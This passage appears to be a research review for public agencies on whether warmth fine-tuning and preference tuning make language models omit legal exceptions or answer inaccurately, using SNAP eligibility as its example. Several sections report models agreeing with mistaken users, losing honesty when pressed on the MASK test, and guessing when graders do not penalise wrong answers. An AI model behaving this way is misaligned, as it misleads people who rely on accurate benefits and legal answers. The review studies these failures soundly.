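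The study tested each model before and after training it to be warmer, using trivia, medical exam questions, TruthfulQA and a test of whether it would promote conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points depending on the test, and by 7.43 points on average. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which probably reflects particular models and harder versions of the questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

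Warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877. Length explains little of the loss in accuracy, because the error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for it.

To test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models did about as well as the originals, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the extra errors.

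### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. A cold rewrite also changes the tone, so the cold models don't show what fine-tuning on these conversations does on its own. Shi and colleagues argue that separating the effect of warmth from the effect of the data requires a control with no added tone, so they also fine-tuned models on the unaltered original replies.

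They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on the original replies and another on warm rewrites, with all other settings the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

| Model | Test | Before | After, original tone | After, warm tone |
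|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

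Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points across the nine rows with the original tone and 5.9 points with the warm one. On trivia, the warm tone lowered accuracy by another 4 points each for Llama and Qwen, but the warm DeepSeek model scored 9 points higher than its plain counterpart.

Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training conversations run over many turns and often involve creative or casual requests, while the tests consist of single factual questions. To check this, they fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples drawn from tasks closer to the tests, again with warm replies. The average loss fell to 1 point or less on each of the three tests. The new data included medical exam questions like those in MedQA, which may have helped on that test, but nothing from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA.

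### What remains of the warmth effect

Little of the effect remains on small models and plain factual questions, but it is larger when models are pressed to agree. The researchers also used MASK, a set of 125 cases that first establish what a model believes and then press it to say otherwise, for instance by asking for an article that calls the moon landing a hoax. After fine-tuning on warm replies from the closer-matched data, the share of honest responses fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek.

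Shi and colleagues also trained versions whose tone varied with the subject, for example direct for mathematics and firm when correcting a user. On both training sets, all three models were more honest than the uniformly warm ones. However, scores on this test vary widely. Fine-tuning on the original conversations, without changing their tone, doubled Qwen's score and cut DeepSeek's by more than a third. On those conversations, the warm models were also more honest than the plain ones. Warmth itself may therefore do less harm than using it in every reply, including those that should correct someone.

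The main gap in Shi and colleagues' reply to the preprint is larger models. In that preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the cold control on two models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. They added GPT-4o in the final version, but trained its cold copy more gently than its warm one. Cold fine-tuning did little harm to any of the three. Llama-8b was the only warm model in the study whose score fell on a general knowledge exam, which suggests that fine-tuning of any kind damages small models more easily.

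Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, at twice the learning rate, but made one pass through the data instead of two. The original replies came from an older chatbot, and imitating them may have made newer models perform worse in a way that imitating new rewrites in a cold tone would not.

Training a large model to be warm makes it less accurate than training it to be terse. Nobody has yet compared warm replies with unaltered ones on a large model, so we don't know how warmth affects its accuracy relative to an ordinary tone.

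Both experiments mainly used supervised fine-tuning. The models learned to imitate warm replies written by another model, without using human choices or reward scores. The experiments are relevant to preference tuning only if people's choices also push models towards warmth, which neither experiment tested.

The closest thing to preference tuning in this dispute is a small trial that Shi and colleagues describe as preliminary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring its replies mainly for empathy. Trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, while scores on TruthfulQA and mathematics did not change. They trained one model once, with no comparison run using a different reward, so either the empathy reward or the extra training might have caused the losses.

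Instructions can have similar effects without any training, which matters to agencies that write their own. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to behave like the user's closest and most supportive friend, and its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the scoring required an exact match and could have marked correct but chatty replies wrong. Llama's trivia score rose slightly under the same instruction, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 55.0% to 42.6%. Telling the models to keep warmth for emotional subjects and answer factual questions directly raised GPT-4o-mini's trivia score to 74.6% and Llama's medical score to 61.8%, both above their starting points. The friendly persona goes well beyond the plain, warm phrasing that Code for America recommends, so these figures don't count against its advice.

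### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, which includes questions on law, health and business. Its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses questions revised in October 2026 and lists guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

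The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread. It leaves out every question the model got right:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 has a rate of 10%, although it made the same number of errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis ranked it second for the share of questions answered correctly.

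The leaderboard also has a net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left most of the rest unanswered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. By this arithmetic, its rate was even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Someone asking about benefits might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which got fewer questions right but left more unanswered instead of answering them wrongly.

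All three companies routinely use preference tuning. If it forced models to answer without the correct information, all three companies' rates should be high, but Google's are not. Developers can evidently choose how readily a model gives such answers.

The spread can't show what preference tuning contributes, because these models also differ in size, data and every other part of their training. Guessing may also come from how models are graded. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to guess. A model that earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" should always guess, even if its training uses no human preferences.

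### Eligibility questions with the official text at hand

An assistant that answers from retrieved regulations doesn't have to remember SNAP's income limits. Losses on trivia and medical exams and the AA-Omniscience rates therefore matter less, as long as the search finds the right passage. When the search fails, the assistant must either report the failure or answer from memory, so its tendency to guess matters again.

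The reading task that Wen and colleagues used is the closest match. Their evaluators had the source in front of them, yet accepted about two-thirds of the preference-tuned model's wrong answers. A benefits assistant could similarly quote the 20-hour exemption accurately, build a persuasive case on it and omit the meal-plan rule. Few users will check the regulation. Current models read far better than Llama-2-7B did, though, so they should give fewer wrong answers.

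The tendency to agree with mistaken users could also carry over, because the mistake is in the question whatever the search returns. When a student wrongly assumes that working 20 hours is enough, the retrieved rule gives the assistant grounds to disagree, but these experiments didn't give models a text that contradicted the user. Distress could matter too, since people often ask about benefits when they have run out of money. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model sometimes responded to emotional medical questions by directing the user to crisis support without answering them.

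The findings on confidence scores are harder to apply here. A score from 0 to 10 rates how likely an answer is to be right. The complete SNAP answer includes "you might qualify" because the student hasn't mentioned a household or a meal plan, and a perfectly calibrated model that knows the whole regulation should give the same answer. Better calibration would not necessarily lead an assistant to ask for those facts.

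The factual accuracy tests in these experiments also had one correct answer per question, so none penalized a true answer that left out an exception. Shi and colleagues included 500 legal examples in their second training set, but none of their eleven tests covered law. A model could keep the same score on all eleven after tuning but start omitting the conditions of an eligibility rule.

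## Rules with exceptions, and preference tuning on legal questions

A model may leave out an exception because it can't apply the exception, and that would happen with or without preference tuning. So it matters whether models can apply rules with exceptions when given the full text.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Many eligibility rules take the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Under SNAP's student rule, for example, a student with no other exemption must be enrolled less than half-time (A) unless they have an approved work-study job (B). The work-study exemption does not apply if a break of a full month or longer interrupts the job (C). The student therefore meets the rule if A is true, or if B is true and C is false.

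| A: enrolled less than half-time | B: has work-study | C: on a long break | Passes the student rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes |
| No | No | Yes or no | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that applies only the basic rule gets the third row wrong, and one that applies the exemption but goes no further gets the last row wrong. The actual rule has a further exception, under which a student who keeps working in the programme during the break stays exempt. That exception helps only students who already have work-study. In other rules, the last exception applies to everyone, so a model has to detect each "unless" and identify what it modifies.

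### Nested exceptions in 2026 models

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the text of a rule and a list of facts about an applicant, and asked whether the applicant qualified. Of their 225 scenarios, 99 concern two requirements for British citizenship that people can meet in any of several ways, such as passing a test or being 65 or over. The other 126 use two invented texts with nested exceptions, a law on spacecraft crews and a construction insurance policy.

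The larger models had little trouble with rules that have separate routes. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got all 99 citizenship scenarios right, but the much smaller GPT-5-nano got only 21 of the 43 on the English-language requirement right.

The spacecraft law was harder. It requires pilots to have a licence and 500 flight hours, but exempts those aged 60 or over, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence every time, as if the exemption for experience depended on age. The researchers ran ten trials of each of the seven scenarios it had failed. None of the 70 answers was correct, so taking the most common answer from repeated runs would not have helped.

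By April, most of these failures had disappeared.

| Model and test | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spacecraft | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, spacecraft | 68 of 68 | Not retested |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

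The April insurance test included 16 extra scenarios. The model names were the same in both months, and Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced updates. A fault in the March test could also explain them. The team had already corrected one result after finding that its software cut off some answers, and it withdrew another that it could not reproduce. If the models did change, an agency that tests an assistant before launch could unknowingly be running a different one a month later.

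The researchers also tried to fix Opus 4.6's March errors with a prompt that warned about exception chains and told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. This was only one prompt, and a different one might work better. But an agency that adds "remember to consider all exemptions" to its instructions should also check whether the assistant wrongly tells people they qualify.

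All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops a competing rule engine and is piloting it in British immigration work, so they have an interest in showing that language models fail. They wrote 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing which ones models got wrong, and their engine's perfect score measures agreement with formal rules that the team supplied. But they published their test materials and reported the April results, which weaken their case.

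They also wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which the strongest models still made one or two mistakes. GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, without extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason a little first. The reasoning setting could also matter in a public service assistant, since agencies may turn it down to save time and money.

### Tests on real statutes

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of models on American tax, housing and immigration rules and on airline baggage fees. It contains 6,232 tasks and reports results on small subsets chosen for difficulty. The models either answered directly or translated the rule and the facts into a short program that computed the answer.

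The best model calculated the right tax in 44% of the hard cases. The housing and immigration questions each had two possible answers, and the researchers used a score that weights both equally and is about 50 for random guessing. The best scores were 47 for housing law and 72 for immigration appeals. No model scored above 32 when answering the housing questions directly. Scores that far below chance are probably due to how the researchers selected the questions.

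Results also depended heavily on the format. OpenAI's o3 calculated 91% of the hard baggage fees correctly when it wrote programs after seeing examples, but only 19% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on tax when it answered directly (41%) than when it wrote programs (22% at best). A low score may therefore be partly due to the test's format. The margins of error are also wide, around 15 points either way on the 35 hard tax problems.

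The newest model in this test, GPT-5.2, is about a year old, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on the main nested-exception tests in April, so today's best models can probably apply a three-level chain when they have the rule and the facts. Cheaper models may still fail, as GPT-4.1-mini did in April.

This makes inability a less likely explanation when a leading model omits the meal-plan rule it has just retrieved. But both studies graded the model's conclusion, and a model can apply an exception correctly yet leave it out of its explanation to the user. Whether it includes the exception may depend on what its training rewarded.

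### Ranking legal answers

The closest evidence on that question comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). They built LegalRewardBench, a set of 1,220 pairs of legal answers in which one answer is better for a stated reason.

They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it. For each question they assembled six sets of passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine others, and three contained only other passages. Four language models answered the question from each set, which produced 2,400 answers.

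Another language model labelled the answers, and the researchers compared them in pairs on four criteria in a fixed order. The first criterion on which two answers differed determined which one was preferred, and the researchers discarded ties.

| Order | Criterion | The better answer | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer behaviour | Answers if the passages contain the answer, and declines if they don't | 957 |
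| 2 | Faithfulness | Makes claims that the passages support | 169 |
| 3 | Correctness | Reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer | 56 |
| 4 | Completeness | Includes the rule, condition, exception or qualification needed to justify the conclusion | 38 |

The labelling instructions distinguish useful conditions from empty hedges. If the reference answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days", "It depends on the facts" counts as incorrect. If the reference allows an appeal only within thirty days, "Yes, an appeal is allowed" counts as incomplete. Preference data labelled this way would reward the conditions in the complete SNAP answer but not vagueness.

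But completeness is the last criterion, so a complete answer with one unsupported side remark loses to an answer that omits an exception but makes only supported claims. The short SNAP answer would probably lose at the second step for promising $306 a month, before anyone considered the missing meal-plan rule.

No lawyers checked the labels. Three other language models labelled the same answers, and the four models agreed with one another on completeness about 92% of the time. This shows that the labels don't depend much on which model assigns them, but all four could share the same mistakes.

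### Judgements before tuning

Franzone and colleagues tested whether models rank the better answer in each pair higher. For an ordinary language model, they calculated how likely the model was to write each answer, given the question and passages, and counted the more likely answer as its choice. Before tuning on such pairs, Ministral-8B chose the better legal answer 59% of the time and Gemma 2-2B 62%, compared with 50% for random choice.

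LegalRewardBench has too few completeness pairs to show much about missing exceptions, but the researchers also used ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark with more of them. On its question-answering pairs, the ordinary models favoured the more complete answer only 24% to 40% of the time. These rates are low in large part because the researchers scored each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its words, so every extra word lowered the score. For the legal pairs, they used the average per word.

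Reward models that output a score directly don't have this built-in penalty. An older model from the Skywork family chose the more complete answer exactly half the time. When the passages did not contain the answer, it rarely (2% of the time) scored the reply in which the assistant admitted this above the one in which it answered anyway. An assistant trained to raise its scores from that reward model would learn to answer even when the search had not found the right rule.

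Strong models do better on a different benchmark with the same name, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,331 pairs of answers in Chinese that people checked against legal criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer 87% of the time, while none of the trained reward models exceeded 79%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised Opus 4.7 to 92% and GPT-5.2 from 81% to 89%. A developer could therefore improve legal preference data by using a stronger judge and showing it the correct answer.

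### The effect of tuning and of length

Franzone and colleagues then tuned the models on several versions of the data with DPO, which trains directly on the pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the better legal answer.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
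| Legal, balanced for length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, balanced for length | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The largest gain was 25.6 points. The original legal pairs added little, which the researchers attribute to the difference in length between refusals and answers. Refusals averaged about 11 word fragments and the answers paired with them about 100, so length alone almost always distinguished them. The researchers had a model lengthen the short replies, for example by expanding a one-line refusal into two or three sentences explaining what the passages lacked.

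These rewrites changed more than length, however. Where the fault had been refusing to answer an answerable question, the rewrite replaced the refusal with an answer based on general knowledge instead of the passages, which is a different fault. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way, so a tuned model might have scored well partly by recognizing the style of the rewrites. Huang and colleagues used test pairs with unedited model answers and found that training reward models on legal data gave only limited and inconsistent gains.

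Supervised fine-tuning of Ministral-8B on the better answers in the same data raised its accuracy on the rewritten legal test pairs from 56% to 58%, while DPO raised it to 92%. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the better answers, so it does little to teach the model how they differ from the worse ones.

The headline gain is very weak evidence that tuning helps with missing exceptions, because completeness decides the better answer in only 2 of the 156 pairs in the final test. On the general benchmark's completeness questions, tuning raised Ministral-8B's score from 28% to 50%, so it no longer favoured the less complete answer but did no better than chance.

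The researchers also reviewed 40 of the tuned model's remaining errors on that benchmark. In 55% of them, the better answer set out several points, such as statutes, exceptions and qualifications, and the model favoured a shorter one that gave only the conclusion. They suggest that refusals dominated the training data. For every pair in the legal set that is decided by completeness, about 25 are decided by whether to answer. Adding completeness pairs might help, but they have not tried it.

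Some of what the models learned carried over to another country's law. Before tuning, Ministral-8B favoured "Yes" on almost all of 500 yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes, even when given the statute. A benefits assistant with this bias would tend to tell people they qualify. After tuning, Ministral-8B was right on 61% of the questions where the answer was yes and 74% of those where it was no. Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points each, so the effect may not be general.

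All these results concern how models score answers that already exist. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the tuned models write better ones.

### Fewer invented statutes

Other studies did examine what models write after preference tuning on legal material. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained the models GLM4-9B and Qwen2-7B to answer questions on Chinese law. The preferred answers cited statutes that the researchers had matched against a legal database, and the rejected answers were the models' own attempts.

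The models were tested on 1,988 questions, and a cited statute counted as correct only if its name, number and content were all accurate. The study's own variant of DPO runs for three rounds, drops questions once the model answers them well, and partly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer directly.

| Training | Correct statutes, GLM4 | Correct statutes, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| None on this data | 6.5% | 7.5% |
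| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then their variant | 38.4% | 27.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Ordinary DPO added less than 2 points for either model, while the variant added 11 for GLM4 and 3 for Qwen2. DPO did more for relevance, which was rated on a ten-point scale for how well the cited statutes fitted the question. GLM4's score rose from 5.1 to 5.8 with fine-tuning and then to 6.9 with DPO.

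The answers also moved closer to the reference answers in wording and meaning, so the gain in accuracy didn't reduce general quality. But even the best version still got most of its statute citations wrong. These small models answered from memory, and an assistant with retrieval shouldn't need to remember statute numbers.

### Refusals that match the evidence

For an assistant that does use retrieval, recognizing when the search has failed matters more. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on Australian legal questions. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with the right passage, where the answer was preferred over a refusal, and once with a wrong passage, where the refusal was preferred.

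Before this training, the model refused 87.3% of the time when it had the wrong passage, but also 53.2% of the time when it had the right one. Afterwards, it refused 99.3% of the time with the wrong passage and 1.5% with the right one. Changing the prompt had not improved both rates. When the researchers removed the instruction to refuse if the passage was insufficient, the model answered nearly every question that had the right passage, but it no longer refused reliably when the passage was wrong.

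The wrong passages came from unrelated documents chosen at random, which makes them easy to spot. The four models that wrote the answers for Franzone and colleagues refused 95% of the time when given random passages, but only about 74% of the time when a search had picked passages that resembled the question. A failed search about SNAP would usually still return something about SNAP, and it might return the 20-hour exemption without the meal-plan rule. Neither study tested a passage that gives a rule but omits its exception.

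Preference data can also target faulty reasoning directly. For *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model diagnose a small model's mistakes, such as misreading a term in a statute. For each kind of mistake, the stronger model then wrote a rejected answer that repeated it and a preferred answer that corrected it. On questions about whether a conclusion follows from a tax statute, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59% to about 75%. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO, so it is unclear how much the preference stage contributed.

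### What the preference data reward

These studies show that preference tuning does not always make legal answers less accurate. Their training data rewarded real statutes, justified refusals or sound reasoning, and the models improved in those areas. Data that reward other qualities should have a different effect.

*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers European financial rules, shows that language models acting as judges can favor answers with invented citations. A model trained by imitation wrote answers averaging 300 words with about five citations, while versions trained with DPO and related methods wrote 200 to 237 words with fewer than two citations. The judges gave the longer answers a 68% win rate, against about 50% for the others, although most of the extra citations were invented. If a developer used those judges to choose between answers, preference tuning would encourage false citations.

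*RLearner-LLM* (2026) reports a similar reversal. In 69% of comparisons, GPT-4o-mini chose a wordy model's answers over those of a preference-tuned model that did better on an automatic test of logic. The paper attributes losses in logical accuracy to the signal developers use to build the preference data, not to DPO itself.

Whether general preference data reward exceptions depends on how often the raters, who may not know the law, notice them.

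### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared one model's answers about eligibility rules before and after general preference tuning. The comparisons of truthfulness and confidence used general preference data but did not include legal questions. The legal studies used preference data designed to make answers more accurate. Neither group of studies measured how general preference tuning affects the conditions and exceptions in an answer about benefits.

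Much of the material for such a test already exists. Leng and colleagues studied confidence using public releases of the same models from before and after preference tuning. The public test set from Simpson and colleagues includes benefits scenarios that their paper does not analyse. Graders would have to check which conditions and exceptions each written answer states, because an answer can reach the correct verdict and still omit some of them.

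Preference tuning could make a model more or less likely to state exceptions to legal rules, but LegalRewardBench suggests one reason for concern. Although the dataset was designed to reward completeness, only 38 of its 1,220 pairs were decided by a missing rule, condition, exception or qualification. Such pairs are probably even rarer in general preference data, where few questions are about law. If so, ordinary preference tuning would do little to teach a model to include exceptions, and a mild preference for short or confident answers could be enough to make it omit them.

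## Plain language and the simplification of law

Governments were asking their staff to explain the law briefly and simply long before agencies used language models. An assistant that retrieves official guidance therefore often starts from text that someone has already simplified.

The US government describes plain language as communication that people understand the first time they see or hear it. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, a pilot study on medical consent, lists the main techniques: common words, short and simple sentences, the active voice, the present tense and a focus on what readers want to know. The first four concern wording, but the last means choosing what to leave out, and readers may not want to know about an exception until it applies to them.

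The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires American federal agencies to write to the public in prose that is "clear, concise, [and] well-organized" (quoted in Blank and Osofsky, *Automated Agencies*). The British government's content standards for GOV.UK also call for plain English. The case for such rules is strong because most people have no lawyer and must rely on the government's explanation of the law.

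### Simpler wording

Much of the difficulty of legal writing comes from how lawyers build sentences. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, using about 10 million words of text. Contracts contained far more jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt a sentence before it reaches its main point.

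The researchers then gave 184 people excerpts with and without these features. People understood and remembered less of the excerpts that had them, and centre-embedding reduced recall the most. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives an example from a contract that cuts severance pay if a certain tax applies. The original begins with "any payment or benefit by the Company", breaks off for a 22-word definition in brackets, and then gives the condition, "would be subject to excise tax". The rewrite moves the definition to after the sentence, which makes the rule easier to follow without leaving any of it out.

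Plain wording moderately improved recall of legal text, but readers still forgot or missed about half of what they read. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, people without legal training typically recalled about 38% of the original excerpts and 45% to 50% of the plain ones. In a later experiment, lawyers recalled about 45% of the originals and just over 50% of the plain versions.

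A separate group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable. The contract specialist Ken Adams objects in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that this proves little, because the researchers wrote both versions to mean the same thing. He also says the example he examined has unusually extreme legalese. It included "hereinbefore", which appeared in only 201 contracts in 60 days of American securities filings, while "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. Rewriting ordinary legal text might therefore help less.

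Still, the paired excerpts show that a writer can remove legalese without removing conditions. The same is true of eligibility rules. Here are three ways to state SNAP's work-study exemption, all written for illustration.

| Version | Text | Conditions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Legalese | "A student who, having obtained approval for work-study at the time of application for SNAP, anticipates performing such work during the term shall be exempt." | Approval and expected work |
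| Simpler wording | "You're exempt if you have work-study approval when you apply for SNAP and expect to work this term." | Approval and expected work |
| Simpler content | "You're exempt if you have work-study." | Neither |

The last version is the shortest and probably the most pleasant to read, but it is wrong for a student who gets approval after applying, and readers cannot tell from it that a condition is missing.

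### A trial of text simplified by a model

Language models can do this kind of rewriting too. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify text while losing as little information as possible. Other models scored the rewrites, and the researchers' system used the scores to improve its instructions over 824 rounds:

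score = readability (1 to 10) − weighted errors / 10

To find errors, a model split the original into individual claims and looked for each one in the rewrite. A missing claim had a weight of 2 and an invented fact a weight of 4. Omitting an exception would therefore lower the score by only 0.2 points, and a rewrite that gained one point for readability but lost four claims would still score higher overall. Training and design methods other than preference tuning can also put readability ahead of completeness.

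The researchers tested the finished system in a randomized trial with 4,563 people and 31 texts on six subjects, including legal documents such as contracts. They excluded people with a background in the subject. They wrote two multiple-choice questions for each text without seeing the simplified version, so a rewrite that dropped the relevant fact would have lowered its readers' scores.

With the text in front of them, people answered 44.3% of the questions correctly after reading the original and 48.2% after reading the simplified version. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research but 3.5 for law. About 134 people saw each version of the legal texts. The medical estimate comes from groups of about the same size and has a margin of error of 6 points. If the legal estimate is no more precise, the true gain for law could be zero.

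People who read the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Confidence rose significantly for legal texts, even though the improvement in understanding was small and uncertain. A plain explanation can thus make people more certain than they should be, even when the text makes no overconfident claim.

On some questions, people did worse with the simplified version. Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to chance or the rewrite had distorted the text. The participants were also taking a paid survey and had an incentive to finish quickly. Someone who needs food assistance might read more carefully.

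### Simplexity in tax guidance

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) contrast simple explanations of complex law, which they call simplexity, with real simplicity, which would require changing the law. They found three kinds of simplification in tax publications from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Some publications stated contested law as settled, some added a gloss (an interpretation that the law does not contain), and some left out exceptions or other parts of the rule.

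Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, illustrates the gloss with a pizza shop owner who usually spends about $3,000 a year on plumbing but pays $6,000 to fix it after a flood. The owner has heard that businesses can't immediately deduct the cost of "improvements" and looks up the word. An IRS publication explains that improvements "are generally major expenditures" and gives new plumbing as an example. Since the bill was twice the usual amount, the owner would probably conclude that it isn't deductible.

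But the regulations contain no "major expenditure" test, and some of their examples suggest that the owner could deduct the repair. The publication replaces a complicated legal test with one that anyone can apply, and the owner may pay too much tax as a result.

The other two kinds also occur in the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS tool that asks a fixed series of questions before giving an answer. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky imagine a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool asks whether the degree is a minimum requirement for his job. He says no and answers a few more questions, and the tool tells him the cost is deductible. But the IRS has challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. The tool gives a firm answer without asking about facts that could decide the matter, such as why he wants the degree.

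They also imagine parents who ask whether their daughter's swimming scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services she must perform. She has to compete and may have to help with fundraising, so they choose "All", and the tool replies that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, however, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would not cancel it when the student can't take part. The tool never asks about cancellation, so the family could report income they can legally exclude.

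### Emma and the eight-month trip

The American immigration service launched a chatbot called Emma in 2015. By 2020, Emma had answered more than 35 million questions. Unlike the tax tool, it let people ask in their own words and matched each question to a stored answer.

Blank and Osofsky describe a permanent resident who wants to spend up to eight months abroad caring for a sick relative and asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave the country for that long. Emma answered that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status, although someone who did not intend to keep living in the United States could lose it.

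Emma's answer was accurate, but it left out a serious consequence for anyone who hopes to become a citizen. Applicants for citizenship generally need five years of continuous residence, and an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless they can show otherwise. The question did not mention citizenship, but a lawyer would probably have brought it up. Checking each sentence of the answer against the law would not reveal the omission.

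Some simplifications do little harm. Emma also described visas for fiancés of American citizens as a way to speed up the immigration process. These visas let people enter the country sooner, but permanent residence takes just as long. Blank and Osofsky consider this simplification fairly harmless because it is unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that matters.

### Satisfied users and approved answers

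Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, studied automated guidance across the federal government between 2019 and 2023. In late 2021, they conducted ten interviews with officials who ran or supported the most developed tools. The officials said that their agencies vetted every answer and that the tools did not compose their own. One of the tools, Emma, used language technology only to work out what people were asking. Preference tuning therefore can't have caused the omissions in these tools.

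People's preferences still influenced the answers. When users complained about long answers, one agency shortened them. An official there told the researchers that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Agencies also surveyed users about their experience and tried to make tools reply "I don't know" less often. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) points out that these measures reward definite answers even when the law calls for more nuanced ones.

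Critics of preference tuning worry about much the same pressure, except that here staff edited the answers by hand instead of training a model. An agency that switched to a model without preference tuning might still end up with short answers that omit exceptions if it kept revising them to satisfy users.

The officials were also very confident in their answers. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, the only possible error was to give someone the wrong approved answer, and Emma's reply about the eight-month trip would count as correct.

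### Faithful to the guidance but incomplete as law

An assistant that answers only from official guidance can copy its source exactly and still mislead people. For example, copying the work-study exemption from the Food and Nutrition Service's student page would mislead them.

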